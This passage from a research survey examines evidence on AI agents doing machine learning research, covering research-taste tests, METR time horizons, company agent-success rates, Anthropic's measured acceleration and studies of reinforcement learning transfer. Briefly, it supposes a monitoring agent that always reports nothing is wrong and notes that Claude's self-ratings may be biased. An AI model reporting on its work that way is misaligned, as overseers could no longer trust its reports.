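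Researchers' preferences are also an uncertain standard. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could sometimes have been right. Because the test includes only cases where at least one researcher felt sure, it may leave out the difficult choices where exceptional taste would matter most. The result still shows that most current models can't replace an experienced colleague's second opinion on a proposal.

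### Comparing proposals with later papers

Another possible standard for research taste is what researchers go on to do. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) tried using how quickly papers gathered citations. Models did poorly, but the team considered the measure flawed. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) instead tested whether models would propose the sort of work that researchers did next. The team gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing research, including code generation and machine learning systems. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with papers published between January and August 2026.

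The comparison covered the work each document cited and five features of its idea: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Features that papers rarely share counted for more. Human papers don't match each other closely either. In machine learning systems research, a typical paper's closest neighbours among the other 2026 papers covered only about 14% of its idea. Zhong and colleagues therefore treated the match between human papers as the human level. The models reached about 26% of that level for citations and 18% for ideas.

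The models often arrived at the same problems and motivations as human researchers, but much less often at the same approaches and plans. Telling the models which topics were popular did not help much, and neither did generating up to 17 times as many proposals. Some of the proposals that didn't match human work might have been good ideas that people had missed, so experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that matched no human paper. The models' proposals compared best with the papers in presentation and worst in expected chance of success.

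This points to a real weakness, but the comparison favours the human researchers. Someone who published a paper in February 2026 had probably run most of its experiments in 2025 and dropped any approaches that failed. The models had to propose an approach without trying anything. Some of the gap in approaches and plans may therefore come from the humans' experiments rather than from better judgement beforehand. Several of the models were also small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and stronger models might do better.

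### The next step in an investigation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test based on sessions in which its researchers used Claude for open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

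Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested in April 2026, won 64%. Parity with the human would require a score well above 50%, because the cases were ones where the human had chosen badly. Suppose two equally good researchers each choose badly one time in five, independently. When the first chooses badly, the second will still choose well 80% of the time. On those assumptions, an AI model as good as the human would also score about 80% on Anthropic's cases.

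Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison. It also ran the comparison on 127 moments at which the human's next step had been strong, mainly to check whether the judge was biased towards the models, and the models won only about 20% of the time. That set is unfair in the opposite direction, because it leaves out the human's mistakes. A fair test would use moments chosen at random.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since every model was tested on the same cases. It suggests that newer models are better at detecting when an investigation is going wrong. Anthropic still regards three skills as human strengths: choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

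### Why the results disagree

The tests measure different parts of taste and have different standards for a good answer.

| Test | Part of taste | What counts as good | Can the model try ideas out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Designing experiments and interpreting results | Score on hidden data | Yes, for 40 GPU-hours |
| Baig and colleagues | Judging problems and research plans | Experienced researchers' preferences | No |
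| Zhong and colleagues | Choosing problems and approaches | Papers published later | No |
| Anthropic | Interpreting results so far and choosing the next step | Another model's verdict with hindsight | No |

Differences between the models tested don't explain the disagreement, since Opus 5 was roughly level with the best human experts at running a series of experiments but did little better than chance at predicting which proposals researchers would prefer. The research subject may explain some of the disagreement. Safety research often concerns risks from future systems, so even its experts lack clear answers to learn from.

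Being able to test ideas probably matters more. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt. If only one idea in ten worked, a model would find two or three good ones in that many tries, even if it couldn't predict which ones would work. The same model would do badly when asked to pick the better of two untested proposals.

Another of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments supports this explanation. They gave models the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores, and asked them to predict the next score. Repeating the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation alone would produce an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed only about half of the gap between these two figures. They are thus much better at finding improvements by experiment than at predicting them.

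Foresight matters more when each experiment takes more compute, so the models' success with 40 GPU-hours is good evidence that they can do small-scale research but much weaker evidence that they can make good decisions about the largest runs.

### More thinking with the same training

Two of the tests also varied how long a model reasoned, which comes closer than most evidence to isolating reasoning because the model's training stays the same. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 at three levels of effort, and its compute multiplier rose from 0.58 at the lowest to 0.97 at the middle level and 1.29 at the highest. At the highest level, the model needed less than half the GPU time it needed at the lowest, although the intervals around these figures overlap.

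They then stopped the model from sitting idle while experiments ran, which made it think still more. Its efficiency seemed to rise by another factor of 1.38, at 53% higher cost, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 means this could be chance. In these attempts the model often predicted a numerical result before an experiment and wrote down what would make it stop early. Nanda advises people to make such predictions too. The model also searched the literature more widely, so some of the benefit may have come from extra knowledge.

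When Fable 5 compared two proposals, extra reasoning raised its agreement with researchers from 48% to 60%. When it scored one proposal at a time, agreement rose from 46% to 58%. None of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested this way improved in both versions. Showing models examples of researchers' earlier preferences did not reliably help either. Some models picked up crude rules from them, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

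Longer reasoning seems to help more when a model can check its conclusions against results. In a series of experiments, a model can use the extra reasoning to learn more from each result and avoid wasting the next run. With an untested proposal, it has no results to check against, so if its idea of good research is wrong, thinking for longer may only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

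## How AI systems perform on research tasks

The researchers Owen interviewed spent most of their time on implementation and debugging, rather than on designing and interpreting experiments. There is also far more evidence about how well AI models implement and debug than about their research taste. Much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Most of the rest comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which track how their own staff use agents. In some of these studies an agent works alone on an assigned task, while in others a person directs the agent and the result depends partly on that person's skill.

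### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, was one of the first direct comparisons of people and AI agents on machine learning research. Its seven tasks include making a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it does, and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger model. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use.) People and agents worked under the same conditions, with a starting solution to improve, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs, and a way to check their score.

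Whether the agents or the human experts did better depended on how much time they had. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided into several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The starting solution scored 0, so an expert who spent the first two hours reading the code could have almost no points by then and still do well later. The agents tried familiar improvements quickly and then stalled, while the experts kept improving. The human researchers overtook o1 in much the same way in PaperBench.

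People have since lost this advantage on at least some tasks with a quick and reliable score. In TasteVal, the best models kept up with the experts through 40 hours of GPU time.

### Time horizons

METR's better-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In the original method, people attempt each task, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

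*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people *t* hours, *h* is its time horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half), and *b* determines how fast *p* falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 0.8, the model completes about 85% of three-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about five hours. These are the times people need, and the model may finish much sooner.

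Long tasks are the hardest part of the method, because METR has to find skilled people who will spend days on them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January version of the test, had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

Models soon became too capable for this version of the test to measure precisely. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the test had few tasks that the model could not do, so the results gave little indication of where it would start to fail.

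METR added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the results. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with a best of about one hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

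Two other analyses help show how far to trust such numbers. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time hardly made tasks harder for the models, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore less impressive than it looked, but METR's assumption was fairly accurate for longer tasks, the ones that matter for current models.

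ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined how errors in METR's human times would affect its results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical skilled workers. A 27-hour horizon could then be 12 or 62 hours. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than the successful times suggest. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people, which could also change the doubling time. For now, the rate of improvement seems better established than any particular horizon.

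### Coding, optimisation and work that is hard to score

Time horizons are based on passes and failures, but some research tasks have no natural pass mark, because a program can always run a little faster or a model can always reach a slightly lower loss. Comparing how well people and models do is more useful for these tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Two years earlier, on similar tasks in RE-Bench, experts had beaten the agents when both had enough time.

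METR also set some tasks that need human judgement to score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

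Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both accounts could be true if a design can be competent without being worth running. METR's rating is more informative because it records a change over time, and Kinniment and colleagues likewise found models improving on hard-to-score tasks. The finding that no designs were useful is hard to interpret without knowing how often METR's staff find a capable newcomer's design useful. If they find one in twenty useful, a few failures by a model are very weak evidence that it lacks ability.

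Designing an evaluation is more like choosing a research problem than speeding up a program. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring, guess how models will behave, and notice how a model could score well without the ability being tested. Models also did worse than people at another METR task, scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI found a similar divide when it looked for signs that AI progress had sped up. The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly covered programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay hard to establish.

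### Tasks from OpenAI's own research

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, while the jobs researchers give agents at work depend on a company's own code, data and machines. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research jobs for a human supervisor, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

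OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents completed 46% of the tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

OpenAI counted a task as a success if the agent completed it without anyone stepping in. This standard is strict, because an agent that needs a single hint fails even if it saves the researcher three hours. It may also be lenient, because finished work can still be poor and everyday work rarely comes with an answer key to check it against. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers complained about "AI slop" and agents' research judgement.

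The tasks also changed between March and October, so the agents may not have improved as much as the success rate did. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine jobs and 20% of difficult ones. If 10% of the jobs researchers delegate are routine, the overall success rate is 24%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise that share to 60%, the rate becomes 44%, even though the agents are no better. But researchers may instead have given agents harder work as they came to trust them more, which would hide some of the improvement. METR found rapid improvement on tasks that researchers had not picked to suit the agents, so much of the rise probably came from better agents.

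Success varied even more between types of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026) calls the second kind "complex inference coding" in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

### Why success varies so much

Weak feedback does not seem to be the main reason agents have trouble with serving code. If agents did well where feedback is quick and reliable and badly where it isn't, as the dispute over verifiability suggests, they would do better on serving code than on monitoring. An agent writing serving code can measure whether the program got faster and whether the model still gives the same output, much as in METR's optimisation tasks, where models do as well as skilled people. Feedback on monitoring is often worse. An agent that watched only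 SmolLM3's loss, for example, would have missed the bug that was harming the model. Weak feedback could still contribute to the trouble with serving code if agents were unable to test their work on the full system, with thousands of users and many machines.

Difficulty probably explains more. Longer tasks fail more often, and a change to serving code may have many parts that all have to work. If a job has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 87% of the time, it completes the whole job only about 25% of the time. Monitoring may also be easier than its success rate suggests. If training runs are healthy at 70% of checks, an agent that always reports that nothing is wrong will be right 70% of the time. OpenAI's monitoring tasks may have demanded more than this, but a 79% success rate means little unless we know how often something had gone wrong.

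The third possibility is that the model lacks local knowledge, and this is the closest to the argument that general reasoning ability is not enough. Serving code contains many decisions that made sense to whoever wrote it, such as an odd workaround for a fault in a particular chip. A model may have read a great deal of public code without seeing anything that explains that workaround. Monitoring depends more on common knowledge, some of which is in public logbooks such as the one for OPT-175B.

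METR has some evidence of how much local knowledge matters. When it introduced time horizons in 2025, it compared how long its own staff and outside contractors took to do small jobs in METR's code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. They were skilled programmers, so they were presumably slower mainly because they didn't know the code. An agent with no memory of earlier tasks starts each one in much the same position as a new contractor.

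This may also help explain an apparent conflict between METR's results and OpenAI's. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks implies a time horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. But a capable outsider can do METR's tasks from the instructions. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on how long its own researchers would take, a three-hour task might take an outsider 15 hours or more, and the two results could be fairly close. This conversion is very rough because METR's comparison covered only a few small jobs.

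Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks instead that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam compares estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. For the best models in September, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratio falls to 33, still far more than local knowledge is likely to explain.

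Naam considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible, for example because a file is missing or the researcher asked for an experiment that cannot work. If a quarter of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 75% of them, so it would not reach an 80% success rate at any task length. METR removes or repairs tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, but nobody does this for researchers' requests. Such tasks strongly affect comparisons at 80% and have less effect on the comparison at 50%. Naam's figures still reflect a real limitation, because a company that wants to hand over a whole project needs agents that can cope with bad instructions.

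OpenAI could test these explanations by giving the same serving tasks to skilled programmers who had just joined the company, with the same documents and machine access. If the newcomers failed as often as the agents, the agents' problem would probably be a lack of local knowledge or the difficulty of the tasks. The company could then give both groups notes from the people who maintain the code and repeat the tasks. A large improvement would mean that people could write down the missing knowledge.

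### People working with agents

Researchers usually keep working while agents run, and many supervise several at once. The Rundown AI reports that at OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, eleven times as much as before. Over two thirds of the researchers typically ran four or more agents at once at the busiest point of the day. These figures don't measure progress, because an agent can run all night without producing anything useful.

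The obvious way to measure progress is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers and found that AI made them about 20% slower. It began a larger trial that August, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this probably made AI look less helpful than it was, because the developers who gained most from it stayed away. METR also found it hard to time people supervising several agents. The new data nevertheless suggested that recent models do speed developers up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

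METR's next design avoided this difficulty by giving everyone an AI model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud published on 30 November, randomly assigned people to either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Every participant had the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster, much like one of the tasks in RE-Bench. Each had eight hours, counting only the time they were actively working themselves.

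People working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large difference between two models that Anthropic released in the same year. But the comparison does not show how much either model helped compared with working alone, and it leaves out the cost of running them. As in TasteVal, a modest lead in the quality of the final result can appear as a large saving in time. The pilot also covered only one task, which had a quick, clear score, and agents are already strongest at that kind of work.

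The same design could test the insufficiency argument directly. METR could recruit experienced machine learning researchers and able programmers from other fields, and give half of each group the older model and half the newer one. If the programmers nearly caught up when they had the newer model, the model would be supplying much of the knowledge they lacked. If the researchers stayed well ahead, their experience would still matter, perhaps because they gave the agents better directions or noticed bad results sooner.

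Companies have also asked their staff how much agents help. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. But the question was hypothetical, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down. METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of a risk report Anthropic published in February, and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

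Anthropic has since published an estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one example, Claude found and fixed the fault in a broken pipeline, tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Anthropic weights tasks by how long people spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which could be biased. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate among tasks that people chose to delegate, so the two figures are not comparable. An agent could succeed at 90% of delegated tasks even if a company delegated very few.

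Credit for ideas is harder to divide between people and AI. OpenAI's interviewees said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Experienced researchers worked with Codex on these, so the insights are weak evidence of what it would have found by itself. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

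### Anthropic's rate of progress

The most ambitious study tries to measure how much AI is speeding up a whole company. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

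METR's team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without it the rate would be about 1.2, so progress would be about 1.6 times as fast with AI assistance as without it.

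These numbers depend heavily on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to sustain. Mowshowitz also points out that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

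Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that confidential details could help its competitors. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say how far they depended on redacted material, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is therefore stronger evidence than a company's account of itself, but weaker than a study that anyone could reanalyse. It also had no control, since nobody can observe Anthropic over the same months without Claude.

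Even if AI did make Anthropic's progress 1.6 times as fast, agents didn't necessarily do that much research on their own. If people had spent no time on the 26% of work that Claude led in August, they could have done about 1.35 times as much work in total. The rest of the speed-up would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from Claude's help with tasks that people led or from experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time to run. Experienced researchers were directing much of that work, so the speed-up doesn't show how well Claude would do without them.

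## What AI models have besides reasoning

Even if an agent completed a whole machine learning project with nobody choosing the problem or checking the results, that wouldn't show that general reasoning ability is enough for such research. The agent would also have been trained on far more text about machine learning than any person could read, and would have had a lot of practice at programming. A defender of the insufficiency argument could reply that the agent succeeded because it had the knowledge and practice that, according to the argument, researchers need.

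### What models read and practise

Models get most of their knowledge from pretraining. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes an open model pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. A person reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would need about 850,000 years to read them all.

The practice comes from reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each of the 200 training steps used 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. A person taking ten minutes per attempt would need about 270,000 hours, whereas the best Berlin violinists had practised for about 7,400 hours by the age of 18.

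That was an academic experiment with fairly small models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a newer model that was trained on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. Machine learning researchers spend much of their day on the same kind of work, such as reading unfamiliar code and finding out why it fails.

### Compared with deliberate practice

Reinforcement learning meets several of the conditions for deliberate practice better than most human jobs do. Deliberate practice requires a learner who is trying to improve, but training changes a model's parameters after each batch of attempts whether or not the model has that motive. Developers can also have a model repeat the same task from the same starting point as often as they like.

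Training tasks should suit the model's current ability. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a training set called Guru in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They used two models to judge how hard each problem was, and dropped any problem that the weaker model solved at least 15 times out of 16 or that the stronger model never solved.

Feedback should come quickly and show what went wrong. Automatic tests check code quickly, but they often return only a pass or a fail, which doesn't show where the mistake was. Some developers have added feedback more like a teacher's. On many of its coding tasks, Thinking Machines Lab used an AI grader that judged the model's approach as well as whether the code worked. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) presents a training method that finds where a model's solution went wrong and corrects it only from that point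 on.

All of this works best for tasks whose results a computer can check. Reinforcement learning gives a model much less practice at choosing research problems or planning frontier runs, because sixteen attempts at such a decision could require sixteen large training runs. People also get little practice at these decisions, so models and experienced researchers may have the same weakness.

The biggest difference from human researchers is that a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. An agent that spends a day tracing a strange bug won't remember it on its next job unless the agent or someone else saved notes. Notes help, but a researcher who has traced fifty such bugs has also become better at recognizing them. In an interview reposted by Sina as *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says that a longer context (the amount of text a model can work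 with at once) won't solve this, and that agents also need memory, a way to consolidate what they learn, and a way to avoid forgetting.

A company can train its next model on records of the current model's work, and then every copy of the new model benefits from what one copy of the old model learned. But this takes months, and updating a model after each job is risky because new training can damage old skills.

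### More reasoning from the same model

The history of AI progress doesn't show how much came from better reasoning and how much from practice. Epoch AI notes that models began writing out long reasoning, received more reinforcement learning and used more computation per answer within the same few months. Progress sped up at that point on three of its four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a test in which models write machine learning code for unusual datasets, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions. If so, better reasoning alone did not speed up progress on a task quite close to machine learning research, although the comparison rests on only about a year of earlier data.

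The simplest experiment for testing the effect of reasoning keeps a model's training fixed and varies how much it reasons. Results on research tasks are mixed. Extra reasoning reduced the GPU time Opus 5.0 used in TasteVal and improved Fable 5's choices between proposals, but it did not reliably improve other models' choices.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem from 1 to 1,024 and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The untrained Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, solved 20% of a set of competition programming problems on the first attempt, 43% within 16 attempts and 63% within 1,024. It could therefore solve about three times as many problems as it solved on the first attempt. But the gains shrank as attempts increased. Going from 1 to 4 attempts added 13 percentage points, while going from 256 to 1,024 added only 5. On BoxNet, a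 planning puzzle, Google's Gemma model rose only from 9% to 16%.

Other gains in the same experiment could be partly luck. Qwen's score on a multiple-choice science test rose from 37% to 100%, but 1,024 random guesses at a multiple-choice question will almost certainly include the right answer. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, compared with Qwen's 90% on the 2024 problems.

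Separate attempts also don't build on one another, as the steps in one long line of thought do. And there has to be a way to recognise the right answer. A set of tests can do that in seconds for a programming problem, but finding the right learning rate schedule for a billion-parameter model takes a training run for each candidate.

The experiment also allows a rough comparison between practice and extra attempts. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen solved 33% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt, about as many as the untrained model solved within four. On the programming problems, the trained model did better with one attempt, but the two were nearly equal at 1,024, so practice mostly helped the model reach solutions it could already find in fewer attempts. On BoxNet, however, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, and adding 5,000 coding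 problems to the training raised it to 67%.

The researchers compared the strategies the model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the untrained model had not tried on that question. Some of those strategies may have been new to the model, but others may have been too rare to appear in its 16 earlier answers.

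### Training on one subject and testing on others

If reinforcement learning strengthens a general ability to reason, practice in mathematics should help with other subjects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that did well at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains did not transfer to other areas. Because these models had different training histories, the team also trained two versions of one Qwen model on mathematics alone. They trained one by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, and the other by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to copy a stronger model's worked solutions.

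| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After copying solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Medical exam questions | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Both versions learned a lot of mathematics, but the one that copied solutions got worse at programming and at following instructions. The one trained with reinforcement learning kept those skills and improved in other subjects, though hardly at all on the medical questions, where factual knowledge probably matters more.

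The largest gain outside mathematics, from 10.7% to 65.4% on a planning test called ACPBench, is misleading. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the same untrained model on ACPBench, it scored 54.3%, not 10.7%. Different test set-ups can produce such a gap, for instance if the untrained model often gives its answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from learning to present answers in a readable form.

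In the Guru study, which covered more subjects, Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a separate model on 3,000 problems from each of six areas and tested every model in all six. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science whichever area they had trained on. They improved much less at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output unless they had practised those tasks. The team suggests that pretraining had already supplied plenty of mathematics, code and science, so practice in any area could bring that knowledge out. They didn't vary the pretraining, so this remains a hypothesis.

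Practice in other subjects also raised scores less on harder tests. It barely raised scores on ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles, although scores on unfamiliar problems like these should have risen most if mathematics and programming had trained general reasoning ability. However, these were small models, and even the 32-billion-parameter version that practised on every subject scored only 7.6%, so any transfer would have been hard to detect.

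On the Zebra Puzzle, a logic test in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the 7-billion-parameter Guru model scored 39%, while models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. This gap looks like the clearest evidence for subject-specific practice, but it may overstate the difference in reasoning ability. The test gives partial credit, so even careless guesses should earn something. Scores that low suggest the other models rarely produced a complete answer in the required format, which is a much smaller failing than being unable to reason about the clues.

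Later studies differ on how far such training carries over. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a model's other skills but improved them only a little. *Beyond Imitation* reports strong transfer between subjects in two small Qwen models. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents coped better with unfamiliar settings when they were allowed to think step by step during training, even when this didn't improve results in the settings they trained on. First training the agents on examples from selected domains protected against forgetting but made them worse in domains the examples left out.

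The starting model probably explains some of the disagreement. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma the same mathematics training, Qwen's score on graduate-level science rose from 42% to 47%, while Gemma's fell from 38% to 36%. On a test of using software tools, Qwen fell from 31% to 23% and Gemma rose from 43% to 53%. Some of the smaller changes could be chance. Gemma had also already been trained as a chatbot, and it gained only 2 points on a standard mathematics test, compared with Qwen's 12, so it had less improvement to carry over to other tasks.

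If mathematics strengthened a single reasoning ability, both models' scores should have risen on most reasoning tasks. The results better fit a mixture of some habits that help in many subjects and many skills that need their own practice, much as Schunn and Anderson found with psychologists. None of these studies tested machine learning research, so they don't show how much a model's skill at it depends on having practised programming.

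### Taking knowledge away

The third kind of experiment removes knowledge and tests whether reasoning can make up for the loss. A tester could write a new programming library with invented names and unusual rules, then compare a model's work in that library with its work in a familiar one. If the model did equally well after reading the instructions, its skill would not depend on having memorised a particular library, although it would still know how programming libraries usually work.

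*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter model on pairs of rival explanations from the history of science, with and without their names. The model had to say which explanation reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's relativity did with equations that Hendrik Lorentz had explained by an invisible aether. It was right 87% of the time when the explanations kept their names and 48% when meaningless labels replaced them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Relativity was the only case it still got right every time, because the Lorentz factor, a formula used throughout the theory, is recognisable from its algebra even when the symbols are renamed.

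Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Two of the five cases were constructed as controls, so the model presumably had no history of them to remember, yet its accuracy on those also fell, from 83% to 25%. The labels removed the clues to memory, but they also removed information in ordinary words that a good reasoner can use. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles in plain terms. However, whoever writes such a puzzle already knows the solution and may give part of it away in how the problem is stated.

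A more thorough method is to train a model only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed it a few short Python programs and asked it to write others. In one case, they gave it a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for one that decodes it. The model copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

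That is a small but real inference about something the model had never read about. But all its correct programs were either a single line or a slight change to an example, and models of the same design trained on web text did far better. Step 1 of the insufficiency argument would predict this, though the model was also a weak reasoner by current standards. Errors in scanned text were part of the problem. In a controlled comparison, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

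Models trained on old text can also contain information from after their cutoff date. The talkie model picked up some information about the Second World War and the United Nations because modern material had slipped into its training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for this with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff is a sign of a leak, but according to the paper, passing such a check doesn't prove that the training text contains no later material.

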